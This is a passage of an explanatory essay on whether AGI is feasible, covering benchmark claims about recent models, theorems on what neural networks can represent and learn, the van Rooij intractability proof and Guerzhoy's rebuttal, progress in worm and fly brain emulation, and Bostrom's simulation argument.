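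The energy figures don't settle the matter either. Chirimuuta quotes an estimate of 17 watts for the brain and about 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, a ratio of roughly 120,000. But at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 2 megawatts cost $200 an hour, which is less than many lawyers charge, and a cluster can serve many users at once. A system could therefore use far more energy than a brain and still be worth running. Chirimuuta also says that nobody has yet worked out how much computing a model with the relevant chemistry would need, so calling the amount "prohibitive" is a guess.

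### GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and researchers have never agreed on one.

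Astra's results are remarkable and uneven. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal as well as reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person. The test's organisers warn that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is AGI. The AGI Society also lists 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

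Some of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means, and the three researchers Musser interviewed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* apply the term differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates how general a system is from how good it is. He thinks AGI arrived years ago, because the first large language models were already general, though not very good. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas current models need most of the internet. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, uses Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

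Deutsch set a still stricter standard in 2012, when he wrote that a program lacking even one cognitive ability characteristic of people would not be an AGI. Those who hold these different standards could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

If AGI means being able to do most or all of the intellectual tasks that people can do, paid work is a sensible test. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra.

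By this measure, the system that Brockman called AGI still falls short on nearly four projects in five. No single person could do most of them either, since few architects can also animate a cartoon. A system that succeeds on 41% of projects across so many professions has a wider range than any human being. But it still doesn't do most of what people can do, so by that definition AGI doesn't quite exist yet, at least for freelance work. Several current systems would probably qualify under a definition that required only the breadth of a typical educated person.

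We can now learn much more about AGI from these results than from the brain. By 2020 most people in the field already thought machine intelligence was possible, so repeating the argument from the brain could hardly change their estimates. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is evidence about practicality, because it could easily not have happened. The companies had enough computing power, their methods worked, and they found the necessary improvements in time. Progress on the remaining projects may be slower, since they may be the hardest.

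The brain remains the better guide to how much less energy and data intelligence could require. A person's brain runs on 20 watts, and the person becomes a competent adult after hearing and reading fewer than a billion words. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of times as much text and was much less capable, and its successors were trained on even more. A system that learns from less text is therefore physically possible, though nobody yet knows how to build one.

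## Theorems about what neural networks can represent and learn

Most of the systems in the debate over AGI are neural networks. Optimists cite a theorem from 1989, which implies that some network can imitate almost any function, and that would include whatever function turns a person's circumstances into behaviour. Sceptics cite a proof from 2024 that is meant to show that no method could learn to imitate people in a realistic time. Neither result works as a forecast, because neither describes the tasks that developers give their networks or the methods they use to train them.

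A neural network consists of units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, add the results and an offset, and apply a fixed function to the total. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Developers usually train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors on examples.

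### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with a single layer of hidden units can come as close as you like to any continuous function, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded range. In symbols, for every continuous function f on a closed, bounded set X of inputs, and every tolerance ε > 0, there are a number k of hidden units and a set of weights such that

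|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in X, where g(x) = c₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + c_k σ(a_k·x + b_k)

Here x is the list of input numbers, a₁ holds the weights on the first unit's inputs, b₁ is that unit's offset, and c₁ is the weight on its output. The fixed curve σ could be an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. Later work showed that any continuous curve that is not a polynomial also works.

The reason this works is easy to see with only one input. A steep S-curve is nearly a step up. Subtracting a second step slightly further along leaves a narrow bar, and enough bars of the right heights will trace any graph, as in a bar chart. Each bar takes two hidden units.

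The theorem guarantees that some k is enough but gives no bound on how large. If you divide the range of each input into ten, a bar chart for n inputs needs 10ⁿ bars. A small greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so its chart would need 10⁷⁸⁴ bars. This is only one way to build the network, and often a very inefficient one. In 1993 Andrew Barron proved that for functions that are smooth in a particular sense, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, regardless of the number of inputs. The size needed therefore depends on the function, and nobody can write down the function that a person computes.

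The theorem also assumes f is known at every point, whereas a developer has only examples. A bar chart could match every example and still be badly wrong everywhere in between. Landgrebe and Smith point out that even if good weights exist, the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite amount of data will find them.

The universal approximation theorem of 1989 answered one old objection to neural networks. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks without trained hidden units can't compute some very simple functions. After 1989 it was hard to argue that networks in general couldn't represent something. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they allege, and finds that a surprising number are really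 claims about learning. For example, Yann LeCun has argued that intelligence needs an internal model of how the world works, which he thinks language models lack. A large enough network can probably represent such a model, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce one.

### The parity function

A network can represent some functions easily but be almost unable to learn them. The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a string of n bits contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A network with n hidden units can compute parity exactly. The first unit switches on if the string contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts these units. For the string 10110, three units switch on, and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

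Now suppose that only some of the bits count, and the learner must work out which ones from examples. With 100 bits there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets. A guess that is wrong about just one bit gives the right answer for exactly half of all strings, which is no better than chance. The learner therefore can't tell when it is getting closer, and gradient descent depends on that information. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah proved that gradient descent adjusts the weights in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct. In their experiments, the networks never did better than chance at around 30 bits.

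Yet a different method learns the same function with no trouble. Each example is an equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to pin down the subset, and the elimination method taught in school finds it in about a million steps. So parity isn't hard to learn in itself. It is hard for gradient descent. (If some of the labels are wrong, elimination breaks down too, and cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that no fast method exists for that version.)

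Changing the training data can also make parity easy to learn. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that networks can learn it efficiently if each example includes the intermediate results as well as the final answer. Each step then depends on only two earlier values, and 100 bits form 4,950 pairs. The function is the same with or without the intermediate results, so a theorem about the function alone would not reveal this difference.

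### Turing-complete transformers

Language models use a kind of network called a transformer, which produces each token by drawing on some parts of the preceding text more than others. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that idealised transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can.

In their construction, the transformer writes a record of each step the machine takes, including what it wrote and which way it moved along its tape. To read the current square, the transformer looks back for the last step when the machine was there. This requires unlimited steps, and numbers precise enough to tell any two positions apart however long the record grows. The transformer must also look at one position and ignore all the others, whereas real ones blend information from many positions. Real models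 typically store each number in 16 bits or fewer and can look back over only a limited amount of text.

These idealisations aren't a serious objection, since a laptop also has finite memory and we still call it a general-purpose computer. The bigger problem is that Turing-completeness is very common. Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off by a simple rule, is Turing-complete, and so is the card game Magic: The Gathering. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for every program, including any program for general intelligence, but it gives no reason to think that training on text would find them.

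Later theorems by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal are more informative because they take into account how many steps a transformer takes. They assume that its precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. If the transformer must answer immediately, it can solve only a limited class of problems, mostly ones that split into many small parts it can work on at once. If it can first write out a number of intermediate steps that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This helps explain why language models do better when they write out their reasoning, which developers had already discovered by trying it.

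### ImageNet and scaling laws

Networks that worked in practice changed far more minds than any of these theorems. In the ImageNet competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories after learning from 1.2 million labelled examples. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with 60 million parameters, trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Within a few years nearly every serious entry was a neural network.

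The universal approximation theorem, 23 years old by then, already implied that some network could label the photographs. The competition showed that 60 million parameters and 1.2 million examples were enough to beat every rival, and that gradient descent could find good weights, neither of which followed from the theorem.

Scaling results then let developers estimate how much a larger model would improve before they paid to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's error in predicting the next token. When nothing else limited performance, ten times as many parameters cut this error by about 16%, and ten times as much text cut it by about 20%. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

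Nobody has proved that these trends must continue, and the details have already changed. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their model with 70 billion parameters outperformed an earlier one with 280 billion. Forecasts of prediction error also don't show which abilities a model will have. Still, the trends came from real training methods applied to real text, so they are evidence about what the next model will cost and how well it will predict.

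### The AI-by-Learning theorem

Large language models were already in wide use when van Rooij and colleagues published their proof that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each record pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in that situation.

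Dr Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that behaves in a roughly human way. The method must succeed with probability at least δ(n), and success means that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s contains the ones a person might show in situation s, so |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random choice is human-like. Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in any given situation, random choice is right 1% of the time. With situations of 100 bits and both δ(n) and ε(n) set to 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program has to be right only 1.01% of the time, and the method has to produce such a program only once in 10,000 attempts.

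Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation, which means a suitable program exists, and they assume that every candidate program runs quickly. The difficulty they describe is therefore entirely in finding a suitable program.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which each n-bit input has a one-bit answer. You can draw as many examples as you have time for. You know that either some fast program below a certain size always gives the right answer, or no program below that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to decide which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so different. A fast method for solving it would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, which most theorists think is impossible.

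Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were records of human behaviour, with the same limit on program size.
2. Run it many times and collect the programs it finds.
3. Test each program on fresh examples. To tell 51% accuracy from 50%, about 40,000 are plenty.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If none of them does, it almost certainly doesn't.

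Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would be a fast method for a problem thought to have none. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning has no fast method either.

They say this result contradicts the claim that human-level AI will inevitably arrive soon, since nobody can promise to find something without a feasible way of searching for it. They don't think building the mind in pieces would help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. They call any system that companies produce in the near future a "decoy" at best, which seems human in casual use but fails under careful testing. They add that if your AI seems very human-like, you haven't tested it critically enough. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can attribute any success to a weak test.

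Some of these conclusions sound more damaging than they are. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations. But 100 bits can describe 2¹⁰⁰ situations, so a system that was right in 99% of them would still be wrong in about 10²⁸.

They also say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe, at least for text. In one well-known test, a program reads a passage from a novel and has to supply the last word, which people can usually guess. In 2020 GPT-3 got 76% of these right without seeing any worked examples. A program picking at random from tens of thousands of words would get almost none right, so GPT-3 beat chance by a factor of thousands, although continuing a story is only a small part of human behaviour.

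### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in the argument. Dr Ingenia's data come from human behaviour in the informal description, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have no connection with people, so a method that learned human behaviour perfectly might be useless on them. The first step of the reduction would then fail, and there would be no contradiction.

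If Dr Ingenia's method had to work for every such source, the proof would hold, but it would show only that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s. For example, a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards, is quick to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from examples.

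Guerzhoy makes the same point with ImageNet. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so the proof would work equally well if you replaced "human-like behaviour" with "correct labels for ImageNet photographs". It would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, although networks have been doing it since 2012. Guerzhoy adds an easier task to address the possible objection that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, whereas intractability concerns what happens as problems grow. The task is to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint. A simple program can learn this for images of any size, but the argument would rule it out as well.

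The mistake resembles calling a particular SAT problem hard because SAT is NP-complete. If every condition in the problem has only two parts, a fast method can solve it. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure. People playing chess mostly make legal moves, and people writing mostly produce words. This structure might make the learning problem easy or leave it hard, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know which. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

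The theorem sets no lower limit on the difficulty of learning from people, although van Rooij and colleagues said that its idealised conditions gave a reliable one. Perfect data make Dr Ingenia's job easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every possible source of data makes it harder, perhaps enormously so.

According to Guerzhoy, they defend the proof by saying that it allows only data a computer can sample efficiently, not completely arbitrary data. That restriction is real but very loose, since programs that print random letters or hash values satisfy it.

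A better defence of the theorem might start from the fact that a patient person with pen and paper can work through any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour might contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy has several answers. People can't do much of this in their heads, and if the data include what they write down along the way, the problem may become much easier, as it does for parity. If the training data also include the code for the algorithm, the learner may need to infer very little. And if the data omit something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, neither a learner nor a human observer could succeed. To defend the theorem this way, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to intelligence.

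*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, has since published Guerzhoy's reply. Two of the proof's authors still treat the theorem as established. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) cite it as showing that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and use it to warn psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as substitutes for the people they study.

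Some of that advice is sensible whether or not the theorem applies. A system can predict what people do without working the way they do, just as a tide table predicts tides without explaining them. But the article also argues that nobody can automate cognitive science, because generating theories is provably intractable. The same reasoning would have ruled out the AI-written proofs of 2026, since finding short proofs is also intractable in the worst case.

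The intractability results also assume that P ≠ NP, or something slightly stronger. Guerzhoy argues that someone who thinks the mind is physical shouldn't take this for granted here. The Earth produced creatures that speak, so if producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. His reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests a less drastic explanation, that the problem evolution solved was never one of the hard cases.

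### What a repaired proof would need

To prove that human behaviour in particular is intractable to learn, someone would have to define it mathematically. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that there is no universal definition of human-like intelligence, and that people have disagreed about whether behaviour alone is enough since at least Block's table of conversations. Van Rooij and colleagues avoid this dispute by considering only behaviour, but a proof would still need to specify which behaviours are human-like in each situation and how likely each situation is.

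An argument from intractability would also need to specify how the task grows. Intractability describes what happens as the size of the task goes to infinity, but a person's lifetime of experience is finite, so even a correct theorem might not matter for tasks of that size.

The claim that no conceivable method could work has a further problem. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves like a human being. A "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program would be fast and would always succeed for human behaviour. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists in the same sense as the weights in the universal approximation theorem. The useful question is therefore whether people can find a good method with the time and money they have, and a theorem about all possible methods doesn't settle that.

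Every learner has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Learning is impossible without one, as David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems show. For example, suppose each of the eight three-bit strings has a label of 0 or 1, and a learner has seen seven of the labels. Either value for the last label fits what the learner has seen. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the strings, every learner is right about unseen cases exactly half the time.

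People sometimes use this theorem to argue against AGI. *Response to Blake Richards* quotes a podcast in which Richards, a neuroscientist, says that the theorem rules out AGI if the term means "literally good at anything". He immediately adds that the proof covers all possible tasks, a very different set from the tasks anybody cares about. Almost all possible tasks are patternless, so a learner loses nothing of value by doing badly on them. For example, there are about 10³⁰⁸ ways to label the strings of ten bits, and programs shorter than 500 bits can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁷ of them.

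A good bias can greatly reduce the number of weights a network needs. The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 was convolutional, meaning that it checked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This design assumes that an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears, which is true of photographs but false for most possible arrangements of pixels. The network's first layer needed only about 35,000 weights, whereas connecting every pixel to just 1,000 ordinary units would have taken about 150 million.

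Guerzhoy doesn't attribute the flaw in the 2024 proof to inductive bias, but he thinks a correct version would have to rule out every bias that might suit human behaviour. That could be hard, because children learn to behave like people in about twenty years with the help of whatever biases evolution gave them. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never discover biases that work as well, but he knows of no proof that they can't. He expects that if anyone builds a machine with fully human-level language, it will happen before anyone proves that such a machine is possible.

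## Brain emulation and the simulation argument

Engineers could try to build an intelligent machine by copying a brain instead of training the machine to be intelligent. They would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model of each part and connection, and run the model. This plan, called whole brain emulation, assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever brain activity matters for thinking, but it also gives steps for building the machine. Bostrom starts from the same assumption in his simulation argument and asks whether we might be running on a computer ourselves.

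### How much detail to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out the plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* after a workshop in Oxford. Whether it is feasible depends largely on how much of the brain's detail matters. An emulator for an old games console copies what the chips do with each bit and ignores the electrical currents inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a model of the brain can also leave out detail below some level. This isn't possible for every system. In a turbulent fluid, for example, small swirls affect large ones, so a coarse model goes wrong.

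"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated. For most of them, it estimates how many operations per second emulating a human brain would take and when a computer that fast would cost $1 million.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Earliest year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in early AI | No estimate | No estimate |
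| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2048 to 2093 |
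| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | No estimate |

The earlier date in each range is based on how fast supercomputer prices had fallen, and the later one on the slower trend for ordinary computers. Most people at the workshop expected a level from 4 to 6 to be enough. Level 6 needs ten million times as much computing power as level 4, so the cost depended on a biological question that nobody could answer.

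The earliest date for level 4 was too optimistic. The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard test, Frontier, did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. (AI chips, which use less precise arithmetic, have since made that speed much cheaper.)

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had an advantage over AI because people could measure how far away it was. Engineers also wouldn't need to understand how the brain produces intelligence, because an emulation built from a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each one responds would be intelligent.

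### The worm

*C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, was the natural place to start because it has only 302 neurons. John White and his colleagues published its complete wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. It showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where an electric current passes directly between cells. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how White's team tried to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons by hand in coloured pen through printed microscope images. The project took 15 years and combined images from five worms.

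Today's computers are more than fast enough to simulate the worm. Scaling down the level 5 estimate by the number of neurons gives about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, which a single gaming graphics card can provide. Yet forty years after the worm's wiring diagram was published, nobody has emulated it faithfully.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that started in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals travel from the neurons to the body but not back, and the worm can't learn or find its way by smell or temperature. In a 2024 model called BAAIWorm, signals travel both ways, and the worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. However, the model includes only 136 neurons and reproduces only that behaviour. Its developers also adjusted the strengths of the connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms,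 rather than taking those strengths from the wiring diagram.

They had to do this because a wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not what they do to each other. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, and B connects back to A. The diagram looks the same whether B excites or inhibits A, but in the first case a brief touch can start activity that keeps itself going, while in the second the activity dies down.

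Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much the wiring diagram leaves out. They bred worms whose neurons respond to light, switched on one neuron at a time and watched the others. In 113 worms they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the pairs in the head, and found reliable responses in 1,310. They then compared these measurements with a model that was based on the wiring diagram and estimated from gene activity whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

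The wiring was some help, since pairs that the model predicted would respond strongly tended to respond more. But the model predicted the size of each response less accurately than assuming the same average response for every pair. Choosing the best-fitting strength and sign for each known connection improved the model, but its predictions still matched the measured responses poorly. Some of the mismatch could come from the model's other simplifications.

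Some of the mismatch with the wiring diagram came from neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release. These drift through the surrounding fluid and affect any cell with the right receptor, even if no synapse connects the two cells. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* calls this "wireless" signalling and provides a draft map of it. One neuron, AFD, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY across a synapse, but a peptide makes its overall effect excitatory. When Randi and colleagues tested mutant worms that can't release most neuropeptides in the normal way, the results matched the wiring diagram better.

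According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age, so data pooled from many animals may not describe any one of them.

The lack of a digital worm isn't strong evidence that emulation is infeasible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and biologists couldn't switch worm neurons on with light until 2005. But the lack of a digital worm shows that the wiring diagram was a smaller part of the job than many people had assumed.

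### The fruit fly

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. AI traced the neurons through the images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the connectome into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of the connection, and the chemical a neuron appears to release determines whether it excites or inhibits. The one remaining unknown was the effect of a single synapse, which the team set so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors made a neuron that extends the mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then tested 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming,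 and 91% were correct.

The fly model did surprisingly well after the worm results, probably in part because its tests were easier. Shiu's team mainly examined two circuits that biologists already understood well, whereas Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across most of the worm's head. The fly model also leaves out gap junctions, hunger, hormones and learning, and its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living brain. The result suggests that wiring explains a good deal about a fly's reflexes but much less about the rest of its behaviour.

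Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covers about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system. They took the connections from the wiring diagram and found the neuron properties it lacked by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known features of real neurons, such as the direction of movement each type prefers. Machine learning had filled in some of what the diagram omitted, but it relied on a guess about what the circuit is for.

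### Virtual fly bodies

In March 2026 a start-up called Eon Systems showed a simulated fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body.

Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The team combined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model with an existing simulation of a fly's body. The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

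1. Events in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the legs, which changes what the fly senses next.

A real fly has over 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon chose by hand how sharply the body should turn for a given level of activity, and the controllers had learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon compares the arrangement to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The visual model runs but has little influence on behaviour, and Eon calls it somewhat "decorative". The brain model affects when the fly turns, grooms and eats, but it doesn't compute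 the movements needed to walk. Eon accepts that the demonstration doesn't prove structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly. A worm's nervous system can't contain a program for walking on six legs, so the trained network must have supplied the skill. Realistic movement in a virtual animal is therefore weak evidence that its brain model is right.

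In September 2026 researchers published the first complete map of an adult male fly's central nervous system, covering the brain and the nerve cord that controls the legs. People soon posted videos of virtual fly brains playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the code he could find and wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies." Most of the demonstrations didn't include a full loop from sensation to movement, and the *Beat Saber* player had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

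Mason McGill of the Janelia Research Campus presented a more convincing model in November. According to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu Yue, 2026), McGill's team linked each of the 96 muscles in the fly's legs to the neurons that contract it, and did the same for thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the team prompted the virtual fly to turn, a group of its command neurons produced activity like that of living flies making similar turns. Activating those neurons while the virtual fly walked forward made it turn. The model's predictions about individual neurons can be wrong even when the walking looks right, so checking them is a stricter test of the brain model than checking the walking alone.

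### Mice and humans

The largest detailed map of a mammal's brain, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, or about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have checked the reconstructions of only a small fraction of the neurons. Before scanning the tissue, the researchers recorded activity in tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. An artificial neural network trained on such recordings can predict how the neurons will respond to new videos. It learned this from the activity, without having to reproduce the mechanism behind it, and it doesn't see, move or remember as a mouse does.

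Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 for the original worm connectome and costs about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the cost with current methods would be higher, but the cost per neuron has fallen a long way and may keep falling.

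That would pay only for mapping the brain's structure. Nobody has recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-neuron resolution, and physical limits may prevent anyone from doing so in a mammal. To emulate a person, researchers would have to work out what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They would first need to learn how to do this in small animals, where they can check their answers.

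Earlier forecasts underestimated these difficulties. In 2009 Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate rodent brain tissue, said that a detailed model of the human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later launched the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion. The project produced useful tools and data but no emulated brain. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, the Allen Institute says that scientists now think human brain emulation will eventually happen and is probably a few decades away. The evidence that it will eventually happen is considerably better than the evidence for that timeline.

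Meanwhile, AI systems learned to write software, discuss almost any subject and prove theorems, none of which required scanning a brain. Progress towards emulation could be measured, but that didn't make emulation the fastest route to general intelligence. AI developers had an easier job because they needed only to produce useful behaviour, by any mechanism that worked.

Emulation would still offer a person's own memories, which ordinary AI doesn't. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. A faithful emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't. This difference matters for anyone who hopes to preserve a particular person or to study how a disease affects the brain. AI is also speeding up brain mapping,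 so human brain emulation may arrive after highly capable AI and partly because of it.

### Bostrom's three possibilities

If computers can eventually run human minds, a civilisation with enough of them could simulate its own ancestors in vast numbers. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of three statements must then be true:

1. The human species is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have enormous computing power.
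2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning comes down to counting people. Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running such simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. For every real history there are then f_p × f_I × N simulated ones, on average. If simulated and real histories contain about the same number of people, the fraction of people who are simulated is

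f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N) / (f_p × f_I × N + 1)

Bostrom argues that advanced civilizations interested in simulating their ancestors would run an enormous number of these simulations, because they would have so much computing power. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations must then be close to 1, unless almost no civilizations become advanced enough to run them or almost none of those that do are interested in running them.

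| f_p | f_I | N | Share of people who are simulated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 thousand | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 million | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 billion | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 million | 0.001% |

Once a civilisation can run a million simulations, making computers a thousand times more powerful hardly changes the probability that we live in one. Whether civilisations want to run simulations can matter far more. They might ban them as cruel or find them dull. But nearly all civilisations would have to abstain for the probability to be low, because one that ran many simulations could outweigh a great many that ran none.

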